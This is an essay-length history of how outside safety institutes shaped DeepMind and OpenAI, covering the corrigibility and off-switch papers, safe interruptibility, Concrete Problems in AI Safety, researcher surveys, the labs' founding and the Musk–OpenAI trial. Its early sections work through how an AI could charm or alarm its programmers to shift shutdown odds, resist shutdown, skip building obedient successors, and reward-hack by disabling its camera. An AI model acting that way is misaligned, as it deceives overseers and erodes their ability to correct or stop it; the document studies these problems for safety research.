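The off-switch problem, one of the open problems in MIRI's first technical agenda, is the best example of an idea moving from an outside institute into a lab. MIRI posted a paper on it in October 2014 (*New paper*, 2014). The paper, *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and two colleagues, 2015), calls an AI "corrigible" if it tolerates or helps with its makers' attempts to correct it. A corrigible AI does not deceive its makers, repairs or at least reports broken safety devices, and builds only corrigible successors.

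Soares and his colleagues reject penalizing an AI whenever it deceives anyone or blocks its off switch, because the AI would still gain from misleading its makers and so would search for tricks that the definition of deception had missed. They compare the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to fight the heating coil.

They work instead with a model in three steps. The AI acts, then its programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and then the AI acts again. One scoring rule, *U*<sub>N</sub>, rewards ordinary work, and another, *U*<sub>S</sub>, rewards shutting down properly. The task is to combine them into a single rule that meets five conditions:

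1. The AI shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. Any machines it builds obey the button as well.
5. Otherwise it gets on with its ordinary work.

The simplest combination uses *U*<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses the button and gives a fixed reward *c* for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose honest work is worth 10 and leaves a 50% chance of a press. The AI's expected utility is then 5 + 0.5*c*. If it spends some effort charming its programmers, the value of its work falls to 9 and the chance of a press falls to 10%. Its expected utility is then 8.1 + 0.1*c*, which is better than honest work whenever *c* is below 7.75. If it spends the same effort alarming them instead, and raises the chance of a press to 90%, its expected utility is 0.9 + 0.9*c*, which is better than honest work whenever *c* is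 above 10.25.

A *c* between these two values looks safe, but the gap shrinks towards 10 as manipulation gets easier. The 10 also changes. An AI that comes into a fortune has much more to lose from a shutdown, and a reward fixed in advance won't cover the added loss.

Soares and his colleagues therefore tried a method of Armstrong's called utility indifference, which adjusts the reward automatically. They add to *U*<sub>S</sub> a correction that depends on the AI's first action, *a*:

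*f*(*a*) = E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press, *a*] − E[*U*<sub>S</sub> | press, *a*]

Here E means the expected score. The first term adds the score the AI would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, and the second subtracts the score it expects from shutting down. If somebody presses the button, the AI therefore expects E[*U*<sub>S</sub> | press, *a*] + *f*(*a*), which equals E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press, *a*], the score it expects if nobody does. So it will not give up any of its score, however little, to change the odds of a press. Because *f* does not depend on the second action, shutting down is still the AI's best move after a press.

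Unfortunately, *U*<sub>S</sub> has now cancelled out of the first decision. Suppose the AI is writing software for construction machinery, and making the machines obey the shutdown button would take an extra minute. Skipping this step saves a minute of ordinary work, and the correction makes up for any loss under *U*<sub>S</sub>, however great. The AI will therefore skip it, and although the AI will still switch itself off on request, nobody will be able to stop the machines.

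The method also makes the AI plan as though nobody will ever press the button. This leads to the reckless gambling described earlier, because an AI that arranges to press its own button after every loss will count only the wins when it plans.

The paper did at least give other researchers a precise list of conditions and a near miss to improve on.

### How DeepMind took up the off switch

Laurent Orseau, a researcher at DeepMind, and Armstrong were both in Puerto Rico. Their 2016 paper, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, starts from the MIRI work but replaces the all-knowing planner with a system that learns by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. DeepMind had used reinforcement learning to build its game-playing programs, so the problem now applied to the kind of system the lab made.

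Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to switch the robot off and bring it in, so it earns nothing for the trip. Ignoring travel time, a trip outside is then worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended. It treats the interruptions as part of the job, though they were only meant to protect it.

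Orseau and Armstrong proposed that an interruption should temporarily replace the robot's own choice of action, and that the robot should learn as if this would never happen again. Whether it does so depends on the learning method. In a standard method called Q-learning, the robot judges each step by its immediate reward plus the value of the *best* action available next:

reward + *γ* × max *Q*(next state, any action)

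*Q* is the robot's current estimate of what an action is worth, and *γ* is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. In Q-learning, forcing the robot to do something else doesn't change this estimate. Another method, Sarsa, uses the value of the action the robot actually took next, even if it was forced, so interruptions lower the robot's estimate of the value of going outside. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. They then fixed Sarsa by replacing the forced action in its calculation with one the robot would have chosen itself.

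The proof holds only if the robot sometimes ignores interruptions early on, since otherwise it would never explore enough to learn, and the bias disappears only in the long run. Orseau and Armstrong also did not know whether their approach extended to policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. This question became more important when labs later began training language models with methods from this family.

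"Safely Interruptible Agents" solved an easier problem than the one MIRI had set. An interruptible robot does not learn to avoid its off switch, but it has no incentive to preserve the switch or build it into other machines. Still, the paper cites Omohundro and Bostrom for the fear that a superintelligent system would resist shutdown, and proves that even an idealised learner need not. Two years earlier, researchers at a leading lab would more likely have dismissed Bostrom's concern.

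The influence of MIRI and FHI on DeepMind is unusually easy to trace because Armstrong worked on both papers. But like Google's ethics board, it is poor evidence that outsiders could persuade a developer that was indifferent to safety.

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Google Brain, a separate research group at Google, is a more interesting case because its founders had not professed any fear of AGI. In June 2016 three of its researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané, published a research agenda with John Schulman of OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford and Paul Christiano of Berkeley. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, illustrate five ways in which AI could cause accidents with a robot that cleans an office:

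- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because going around it would take longer. Its designers can't list every object it should leave alone.
- **Reward hacking.** If it earns points when it sees no mess, it can switch off its camera.
- **Scalable oversight.** Its owners would want it to throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but they don't have time to check every item.
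- **Safe exploration.** It should try out new ways of mopping, but it must not find out by experiment what happens when a wet mop meets an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** Habits it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

The outsiders' worries are recognisable in the household examples in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". A vacuum cleaner that dumps out its dirt to collect it again is reward hacking. Bostrom's superintelligence does the same on a larger scale when it meets only the letter of its instructions. A machine that damages things its goal leaves out has the same fault whether it breaks a vase or turns a city into paperclips. The army's tank detector, which Yudkowsky used as an example in 2008, had a problem with distributional shift.

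However, none of the five headings covers an AI that resists shutdown, or one that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave, the dangers that had most worried MIRI and FHI. Researchers who thought those fears absurd could therefore accept the agenda and call their work AI safety without addressing those dangers. Whether this was a sensible first step or a dilution depends on how much one worries about the omitted problems.

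Other researchers took up the agenda. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) applies all five headings to programs that improve by imitating natural selection, and *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls the paper a landmark. DeepMind's researchers still used its categories in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), eight years after it appeared. Some of them also worked on solutions. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), they gave a system extra reward for staying able to do other jobs afterwards. A robot that breaks a vase can no longer carry it anywhere, so it earns less of this reward.

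*Concrete Problems* gives some support to both the frontier view and the outsider view. Steinhardt and Christiano had been in Puerto Rico and held FLI grants of $88,050 and $50,000. Amodei, already in touch with MIRI, advised Open Philanthropy in 2015 and sat on the panel that judged FLI's applicants. But he also worked at one of the world's leading labs, and in 2021 he and Olah co-founded Anthropic with others. Many of the paper's ideas came from outsiders, and people inside the labs rewrote them in terms their colleagues would accept.

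### The first safety teams

DeepMind began assembling a safety group in 2016. It hired Viktoriya Krakovna, who had co-founded FLI and helped organise the Puerto Rico conference, and Jan Leike, who had worked at FHI. Amodei left Google for OpenAI later that year and led safety research there, and Christiano joined him in early 2017. Each group had a handful of people, while OpenAI had roughly fifty staff and DeepMind several hundred.

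The two groups soon worked together. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues tackled the oversight problem by showing people pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour and asking which they preferred. A second program learned to predict their choices, and the system then trained to behave in ways the program predicted people would prefer. People had to judge less than 1% of what the system did. Labs later used a version of this method to turn language models into chatbots, so safety research also proved commercially valuable.

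That makes it hard to call these teams a sacrifice. The labs paid their salaries, but a reputation for taking safety seriously also helped with hiring. Belfield (2020) argues in *Activism by the AI Community* that researchers could influence their employers because they were scarce and many companies wanted to hire them. Belfield works at CSER, one of the outside institutes, but the salaries he cites, $300,000 or more for specialists with little industry experience, support his argument.

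### What researchers told the surveys

In 2016 Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 of 1,634 replied. The results appeared in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018). Of those who answered a question about research on reducing AI's risks, 48% thought society should give it more priority and 12% thought it should get less.

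The survey also presented Russell's argument that a system pursuing a goal that covers only some of what people care about will often push everything else to extremes. About 70% of respondents agreed that this was at least a moderately important problem, but only 5% put it among the most important in the field. 63% thought that working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and about 8% thought it was more valuable.

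Three later surveys repeated the question about priority. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues published one in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and AI Impacts, a project led by Katja Grace, ran the other two.

| Year of survey | Researchers surveyed | Replies | Wanted more priority for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 | 48% |
| 2019 | Authors at two conferences | 524 | 68% |
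| 2022 | Authors at two conferences | 738 | 69% |
| 2023 | Authors at six conferences and journals | 2,778 | 70% |

The change between 2016 and 2019 is large, but about a fifth or fewer of the researchers replied to each survey, and those who cared about the subject may have been more likely to reply. The surveys also used "safety" to cover more than control of superhuman AI. The outsiders also had a stake in the answers. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) records that FLI and FHI were both funding AI Impacts in 2015, and several of Zhang's co-authors worked at FHI.

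Seth Baum, a catastrophic-risk researcher who held a Future of Life Institute grant, searched papers and websites for every project trying to build AGI and noted whether each one was doing anything about safety. His *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects* (2017) identified 45 projects in 30 countries, most of which showed no sign of safety work. The projects that did were mostly in companies and said they were working for humanity's benefit, while the academic projects mostly pursued knowledge and ignored safety. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum repeated the survey in 2020 and found 72 projects, most of them still inactive on safety.

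Baum counted a two-person project and DeepMind as one each, so his totals are little help in judging the frontier. His 2017 survey listed DeepMind and OpenAI among the three largest projects, and both were active on safety. This fits the frontier view fairly well, since the norm was accepted at projects whose founders already believed in it. It fits less well with a version of the outsider view in which universities lead and companies follow.

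### Outsiders or progress?

Some of this would probably have happened without MIRI, FHI or FLI. The open letter's signatories gave AI's progress as their reason for acting. Google researchers and others had discovered in 2013 that tiny changes to a picture could make a neural network misidentify it, and this led to a large literature on robustness without help from those groups. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one, years earlier than many experts had expected. Both of that year's lab papers on safety came out within a few months of the match.

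However, AlphaGo's success can't explain the earlier steps. MIRI's paper, the Puerto Rico conference, the letter and the first grants all came before anyone outside DeepMind knew the program could beat a professional. Progress also doesn't explain why DeepMind's researchers chose to study off switches. Watching a program win at Go doesn't naturally lead engineers to ask whether it would let them turn it off, and Orseau and Armstrong cite the people who had already asked that question.

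The surveys are limited evidence of whether AI progress changed researchers' opinions, because the question was whether safety deserved *more* priority than it had at the time. The share wanting more safety research stayed near 70% after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, although one would expect a jump if progress alone drove opinion. But safety had far more priority in 2023 than in 2019, so opinion may have changed even though the share barely did.

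The most plausible account is that progress in AI made researchers willing to listen, while the outsiders decided much of what they heard. Sandberg describes this as FHI's usual method of developing a neglected subject in its "greenhouse" and then handing it over to others. On the four-level scale, the norm that safety is part of AI research had wide endorsement by 2020. DeepMind and OpenAI had also assigned staff to it, but neither had yet given up anything substantial for it.

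Efforts to establish the norm achieved less among developers that professed no safety motive. Facebook's laboratory set up no comparable team, although its head had signed the letter. Google Brain let its researchers write *Concrete Problems*, which took a few months of their time. Amodei left for OpenAI within months of publication and Olah followed in 2018, by which time two of the paper's three Google authors had moved to a lab that already professed the norm.

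## Did the outsiders' warnings restrain DeepMind and OpenAI or help create them?

DeepMind and OpenAI set up safety teams readily because their founders had accepted much of the case for safety before they hired anyone. A good part of that case came from MIRI and FHI. Both institutes wanted developers to learn how to control a superhuman machine before building one, and neither had been trying to start a lab. The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI took the danger seriously and responded by starting to build such a machine.

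### DeepMind's first investors

Shane Legg had been thinking about AGI and its dangers for years before he co-founded DeepMind. He finished a doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines in 2008, and MIRI's Canadian sister organisation gave him a prize for his research. In 2009 he lectured on AGI and its safety at University College London, where the neuroscientist Demis Hassabis was also working. The two founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. In 2011 Legg told an interviewer from LessWrong that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He was probably sincere, since DeepMind was then a small start-up with no product to advertise and no regulator to placate.

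Few investors wanted to fund AGI in 2010. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times investigation based on more than 80 interviews, reports that all three DeepMind founders had some connection to Yudkowsky, and that he introduced Hassabis to Peter Thiel. Hassabis had prepared for the meeting for a year and planned to win Thiel over by talking about chess. Thiel and his venture capital firm invested £1.4 million, DeepMind's first major investment. LittleSis, a database of ties between powerful people, places the meeting at Yudkowsky's annual conference, which Thiel funded, while Metz and colleagues describe a party at Thiel's house. Jaan Tallinn's investment fund bought shares in later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company, by his own account in *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*.

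Hassabis wanted to build AGI before MIRI's circle helped him, and his year of preparation suggests that he would have sought funding whether or not he knew Yudkowsky. But he might not have found it in 2010. Two or three years later, large companies were bidding against one another for AI researchers, and an introduction from Yudkowsky would have mattered much less. MIRI's circle therefore probably brought DeepMind forward by a few years at most.

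DeepMind's founders held an early form of the frontier view. According to Metz and colleagues, they believed that understanding the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world. They also helped alarm Elon Musk, who would later co-found OpenAI. In about 2012, Musk told Hassabis over lunch that he planned to settle Mars in case of disaster on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow the settlers there. Musk had not thought of that, and soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

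### A sale with two conditions

In late 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, who had just built a neural network that recognised objects in photographs far better than earlier programs, auctioned themselves. Google, Microsoft, the Chinese company Baidu and DeepMind took part. DeepMind soon dropped out, and Google won with a bid of $44 million. Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought this was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous, but after the auction he decided that he had to sell the company.

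DeepMind's founders set two conditions for any buyer, as Metz and colleagues recount. Nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee any AGI the company built. Google agreed and bought DeepMind for $650 million in January 2014. Facebook had offered the founders more money but refused the conditions.

This looks like a case of people in AI giving up their own money for a safety norm, but there is another account of why they turned Facebook down. Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), draws on interviews with Hassabis. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong essay about the book, Hassabis rejected Mark Zuckerberg because Zuckerberg didn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. The essay adds that he chose Google mainly because it credibly promised enough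 computing power. If that was decisive, he would have chosen Google even without the conditions and gave up nothing to get them.

Google professed no fear of AGI, yet it accepted two safety terms that Facebook would not. On the four-level scale, this was a norm written into policy by a developer that had not previously cared about it, which is rare in these years. But Google accepted the terms because it badly wanted DeepMind and the owners insisted on them. The owners had little leverage after the sale, and Google's later military contracts strained the weapons term.

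### The meeting at SpaceX

The oversight board first met on 14 August 2015, more than eighteen months after the sale, and reached no agreements. Musk hosted the meeting in a conference room beside his office at SpaceX, his rocket company. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the networking site LinkedIn, also attended.

Four months later Musk was co-chairing OpenAI, a direct competitor, and Hoffman and Thiel were among its announced donors. In a passage quoted in *Book review*, Mallaby accuses the two guests of exploiting what they learned there to "double-cross" Hassabis. This accusation is close to Hassabis's own view and should be read as such. The dates support part of it, though, since Musk had written "Agree on all" to a detailed plan for a rival lab on 24 June, seven weeks before he hosted the board.

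Musk had already decided to start OpenAI by the time the oversight board met, though the meeting may have strengthened his resolve. The same dates therefore count against the kinder story that he started OpenAI because he saw that the board was useless. He had also tried to buy DeepMind himself in early 2014 and lost to Google.

The board meant to oversee DeepMind had two faults that would have been hard to fix. Google owned DeepMind, and the people rich and expert enough to sit on the board were also the most likely to have other interests in AI.

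### Project Mario

DeepMind's founders next tried to loosen Google's hold on the company. Mallaby describes their plan, code-named Project Mario, to turn DeepMind into a separate body with a board of nine. Google would appoint three directors, DeepMind would appoint three, and the other three would be independent. Neither side could have outvoted the other without the support of at least two independent directors.

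Hassabis and Suleyman also looked for a way to leave Google altogether. They persuaded Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards making DeepMind independent, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on an interview with Mallaby. Lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let DeepMind go, but Google refused.

Founders often want their independence back for ordinary reasons, so the plan that Google blocked may not have been only a safety measure. Mallaby himself told Axios that critics have long accused Hassabis of caring too much about beating his rivals and about delivering AI himself. If they are right, he would have had those reasons to want to be free of Google too. The nine-person board is better evidence of a safety motive than the wish to leave, because it would have limited the founders as well as Google.

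The threat by DeepMind's founders to leave was weak in any case. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, estimated that DeepMind had rented 5,000 graphics chips from Google Brain to build AlphaGo, and that the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion. If the cost came close to that, Hoffman's pledge would have covered only a small part of it. Without a better source of chips, DeepMind had little leverage to win concessions from its owner.

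After Google's refusal, the founders' influence over how Google used their work depended largely on their personal standing in the company, whereas an independent board would have stayed in place whoever ran the lab. In August 2026 Fortune reported that Hassabis had stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind.

### Altman's email to Musk

The reasoning behind OpenAI is unusually well documented because lawsuits between its founders made their emails public. Most of the emails below appear in *OpenAI email archives*, a compilation on LessWrong. Both sides chose documents that helped their case, so the collection may well omit dull or awkward exchanges.

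Altman, who went on to co-found OpenAI, had been reading the outsiders. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the "greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and recommended Bostrom's book. The people he thanked for reading drafts of this post and its sequel included Dario Amodei, Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running MIRI, one of the outside institutes.

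On 25 May, Sam Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI" and had concluded "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran, begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and staff would earn what they might at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

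Altman would not have asked whether AI could be stopped unless he thought stopping it might be good, and he got that idea at least partly from the outsiders. But to justify starting a new lab, he also had to assume that if nobody could stop AI, nobody could usefully slow it down either, and that a new competitor would not make the existing ones less careful. He also had to assume that the new lab would be more trustworthy than Google, and would remain so once it needed money on Google's scale.

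In saying "first", Altman also assumed that it matters enormously who builds superhuman AI first. It does in Yudkowsky's picture of an intelligence explosion, where the first builder may decide the future for everybody. If Hanson was right that innovations spread and no project gets far ahead, then coming first is worth much less, and so is a Manhattan Project. Altman shared Yudkowsky's premise, but the outsiders had concluded from it that developers should wait.

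The email is weaker evidence of Altman's own motives, since he was writing to Musk, a rich man whose fears he knew. It does show that by the spring of 2015 an ambitious person could expect this argument to persuade Musk.

### Who should hold the controls

A month later Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. The lab would aim to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", and safety would be a "first-class requirement". Five people would govern it: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. They would decide what was for the good of the world when that wasn't obvious.

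Altman had also been preparing a public letter calling for regulation of AI developers. He now proposed delaying it until the lab was under way, when he could present it as the thoughts of someone doing the work.

In November Altman told Musk that the nonprofit's bylaws would require its board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, and that researchers' contracts would mention this. The rule was more specific than anything in the Puerto Rico letter. But the board was to consist of Altman, Musk, Sutskever and two others elected by the board, so the lab's own leaders would decide whether to approve these releases. Musk's reply discussed the corporate structure but did not mention the rule.

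Musk feared above all that the wrong person would control AI. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad if it won with its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The opening paragraphs he and Altman drafted for OpenAI's launch promised to spread AI widely rather than leave it in a few hands, but did not mention the risk of humans losing control of it.

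MIRI's main fear was that nobody would be able to control a superintelligence, however decent its owner. That fear gives no reason to prefer Musk to Google, unless Musk's researchers are better at alignment. The fear that the wrong person will control a superintelligence has a much more attractive remedy, which is to build it oneself. A founder could move from one fear to the other without noticing, because both imply that AI is very dangerous.

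At least one outside argument reached the founders in its original form. Three weeks after OpenAI's launch, someone whose name is redacted in the court papers warned Musk that giving AI away might increase the danger, and enclosed a post by Scott Alexander, a blogger close to the LessWrong community. Alexander worried that if AI improves itself very fast and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. Sutskever did not dispute this. He answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, at least for recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup".

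The warning changed the founders' private plans within a day, but they didn't correct the public impression that OpenAI would share its work. Critics have since pointed out that secrecy also serves a company's commercial interests.

The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI both professed to fear a careless race, but their labs began competing for the same few dozen people before OpenAI was announced. On 11 December 2015, the day of the launch, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everybody who had agreed to join OpenAI. He proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The next day, OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000.

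### From a nonprofit to a company

By 2017 the founders had realised that AGI would cost far more than donors were likely to give. To rebut Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) published many of the emails that followed. In July 2017, Sutskever listed what OpenAI needed to "be in the business of building safe AGI", but nothing on the list concerned safety. It consisted of the best AI results each year, more than eight times as many chips, a larger staff and an overwhelming advantage in hardware.

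That autumn Musk asked for a majority of the shares in a for-profit version and initial control of its board. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, objected that this could leave him with absolute control of AGI. They pointed out that he worried about Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship", and said they didn't want a structure that would let Musk create one. They also asked Altman whether AGI was really his main motivation.

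Sutskever and Brockman took a risk by sending this message. Musk was their main backer, and within minutes he said he would stop funding the lab unless they committed to staying. Their willingness to send it is some of the best evidence that at least two founders meant what they said about the dangers. They were defending a norm about the concentration of power that they had helped write.

In January 2018 Brockman made the safety case to Musk more strongly. He wrote that OpenAI's biggest tool was the "moral high ground", and that to keep it the lab should try its best to remain a nonprofit. It should also put more effort into the control problem, and not offer the "fig leaf" that Musk had noticed at other institutions. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", he wrote. He wanted to refuse a "down-to-the-wire race", an idea OpenAI published in its Charter that April. In the same email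 he proposed growing from about 40 staff to 900 by the end of 2020.

Musk, who had said that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google, left the next month. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit arm that would cap investors' returns and remain under the nonprofit's control. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year.

### What the trial added

Musk's lawsuit, which accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit purpose, reached a jury in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. They stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge agreed and dismissed the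 claims, and that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The verdict therefore leaves unresolved both whether OpenAI's founders had made a binding promise about safety and what their motives were.

Some of the evidence suggests that safety concerns helped create OpenAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that pretrial filings indicate Musk and Altman agreed in 2015 to build AI more safely than the profit-driven companies behind Google and Facebook, which is consistent with the emails.

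Musk gave a simpler explanation under oath, as quoted in Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*: "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'". Musk said that Page, Google's co-founder, had called him this for objecting when Page said it would be fine if AI wiped out humanity so long as AI survived.

The quarrel could have led Musk to back OpenAI only if it happened before he agreed to Altman's plan. Metz and colleagues place it at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, after he had agreed. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dates it to 2013, which would be early enough. Musk's distrust of Page probably grew slowly and began before any one argument.

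Altman's lawyers tried to show that safety had never been Musk's priority. An OpenAI employee testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" when he challenged Musk over AI safety, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* recounts that Musk admitted not knowing what "safety cards" were, although his AI company, xAI, issues them. He also acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

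Altman testified that becoming a for-profit was the only way to raise enough money for safe and powerful AI, and that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). Each man was describing a business rival more than ten years after the events. The 2015 emails deserve more trust than either man's account because the people writing them didn't know which version of events would later benefit them financially.

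Musk's side called only one expert on AI technology, Stuart Russell, who led one of the five outside institutes. He told the court that the "winner take all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity, SecurityWeek reports. The judge had already warned the lawyers not to get sidetracked by AI's dangers. Russell could explain why a race was dangerous, but that did not show that OpenAI had broken a particular promise, according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case*.

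### Did the warnings backfire?

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone took it seriously, and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

Altman was teasing Yudkowsky, his best-known critic, and had no first-hand knowledge of DeepMind's early funding. But Metz and colleagues confirm the introduction to Thiel, and Altman witnessed OpenAI's origins himself. Yudkowsky does not see his influence as an achievement. He has written that OpenAI's launch wrecked a spirit of cooperation that was just starting to form, and has said he regrets his own part in what followed.

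The charge is that the outsiders made ambitious people want AGI by explaining how powerful it would be, and that their conferences helped those people find money. One commenter on *OpenAI email archives* argues that the founders should have accepted that AI would come without hastening it themselves, and that they made things worse by joining the race in order to steer it.

Supporters of the labs can grant that competition is dangerous and still think the labs were right to join it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Google working alone would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a more careful lab would have a 10% chance. If the careful lab enters and each is equally likely to finish first, the overall risk falls to 15%. But if competition makes both labs hurry and adds six points to each one's risk, the overall risk is the average of 26% and 16%, or 21%, slightly higher than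 if the careful lab had stayed out. In this example, entering lowers the overall risk only if hurrying adds less than five points, and nobody knows how to measure how much it adds.

The other reply is that the race would have happened anyway. The 2012 auction is good evidence, since Google, Microsoft and Baidu were ready to pay tens of millions of dollars for three researchers without prompting from MIRI. Sutskever estimated in 2017 that Google Brain had around 100,000 graphics chips, Facebook's laboratory 15,000 to 20,000, and OpenAI 600. Another commenter on the emails suspects that, without Page to complain about, Musk would have found another reason to build AGI himself.

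Mallaby also leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. *Book review* disputes this, because much of his book's own evidence suggests that Altman and Musk set off the race for reasons unrelated to, say, competition from China. Hassabis had hoped to gather the best researchers into a single careful project, which was probably unrealistic and became much more so once a second lab existed whose founders distrusted him.

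However, companies could want AI researchers without wanting AGI. Google and Facebook wanted better search, translation and advertising, and most of their researchers in 2012 would have been embarrassed to say they were building a mind. DeepMind and OpenAI made AGI a respectable goal for a company. Both halves of the reply may be right about AI in general, but neither accounts for that change.

The case that the warnings helped create the labs is stronger for OpenAI than for DeepMind. Hassabis and Legg wanted to build AGI before they needed an introduction to investors, and by 2013 they could have found other backers. OpenAI's founders said they started it because they feared AGI in Google's hands, and it is hard to think who else would have backed a nonprofit AGI lab in 2015. But OpenAI did not obviously speed up its rivals at first. As late as December 2018, Musk put its chance of being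 relevant beside Google at "0%. Not 1%". It affected the pace of AI development mostly through its language models. Mallaby writes that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, released in late 2022, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled".

People who think DeepMind and OpenAI would have arisen anyway can credit the outsiders with making the labs more careful. Those who think the warnings created the labs have to count both the safety teams and the competition among the warnings' effects.

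### A test with the builders already in it

DeepMind and OpenAI both had founders who already believed AI safety mattered, and outsiders had helped to convince some of them. The labs' conduct is therefore poor evidence of what outsiders could achieve alone.

The two labs also test another assumption of the frontier view, that builders who care about safety can bind themselves to it, and the results are bad. DeepMind's oversight board agreed on nothing at its first meeting, and Google turned down the nine-person board. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei and other researchers went to the board in 2020 to push Altman out. Metz and colleagues report that they were unhappy with the commercial direction the Microsoft deal had given the lab. They failed, left, and founded Anthropic. When OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman in November 2023, investors and staff forced it to back down within five days.

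A defender of the frontier view could attribute most of this to ownership. DeepMind's founders sold their company, and OpenAI's let one large investor become indispensable, so a lab that kept control of itself might do better. *Book review* suggests this was possible but hard, since OpenAI and Anthropic eventually raised enough money without selling themselves outright. DeepMind's founders could not have known that in 2014. Thiel was unwilling to invest further and Google was offering all the computing power they wanted, so they accepted a promise of oversight without the power to enforce it.

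## What did the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles commit anyone to, and did anyone act on them?

In January 2017 FLI tried to get leaders of all the main AI labs to publicly endorse a list of principles. This was a wider but looser effort than that of DeepMind's founders, who had tried to bind a single company through the terms of a sale. The 23 Asilomar AI Principles are named after the conference centre in Pacific Grove, California, where participants voted on them. They are voluntary and carry no penalty, so any force they had came from what the signatories expected of one another.

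### The meeting and the vote

*Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists about 157 participants, roughly twice as many as FLI had brought to Puerto Rico two years earlier. FLI's grant holders met for a workshop before the conference, which ran from 6 to 8 January.

Most of the people then leading attempts to build AGI were there. All three of DeepMind's founders came, as did Musk, Altman, Sutskever and Dario Amodei from OpenAI. Senior people from companies that had expressed no fear of AGI also came, including Larry Page of Google, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Andrew Ng of the Chinese company Baidu and Tom Gruber of Apple. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Russell and Tallinn represented the outsiders. FLI also invited people who thought the outsiders were worrying about the wrong things, including Etzioni, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker. Crawford and Whittaker studied the harm AI was already doing.

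Amodei and his colleague Jack Clark, who both attended Asilomar, helped found Anthropic four years later. Three of the four directors who tried to remove Altman from OpenAI in 2023 had also attended.

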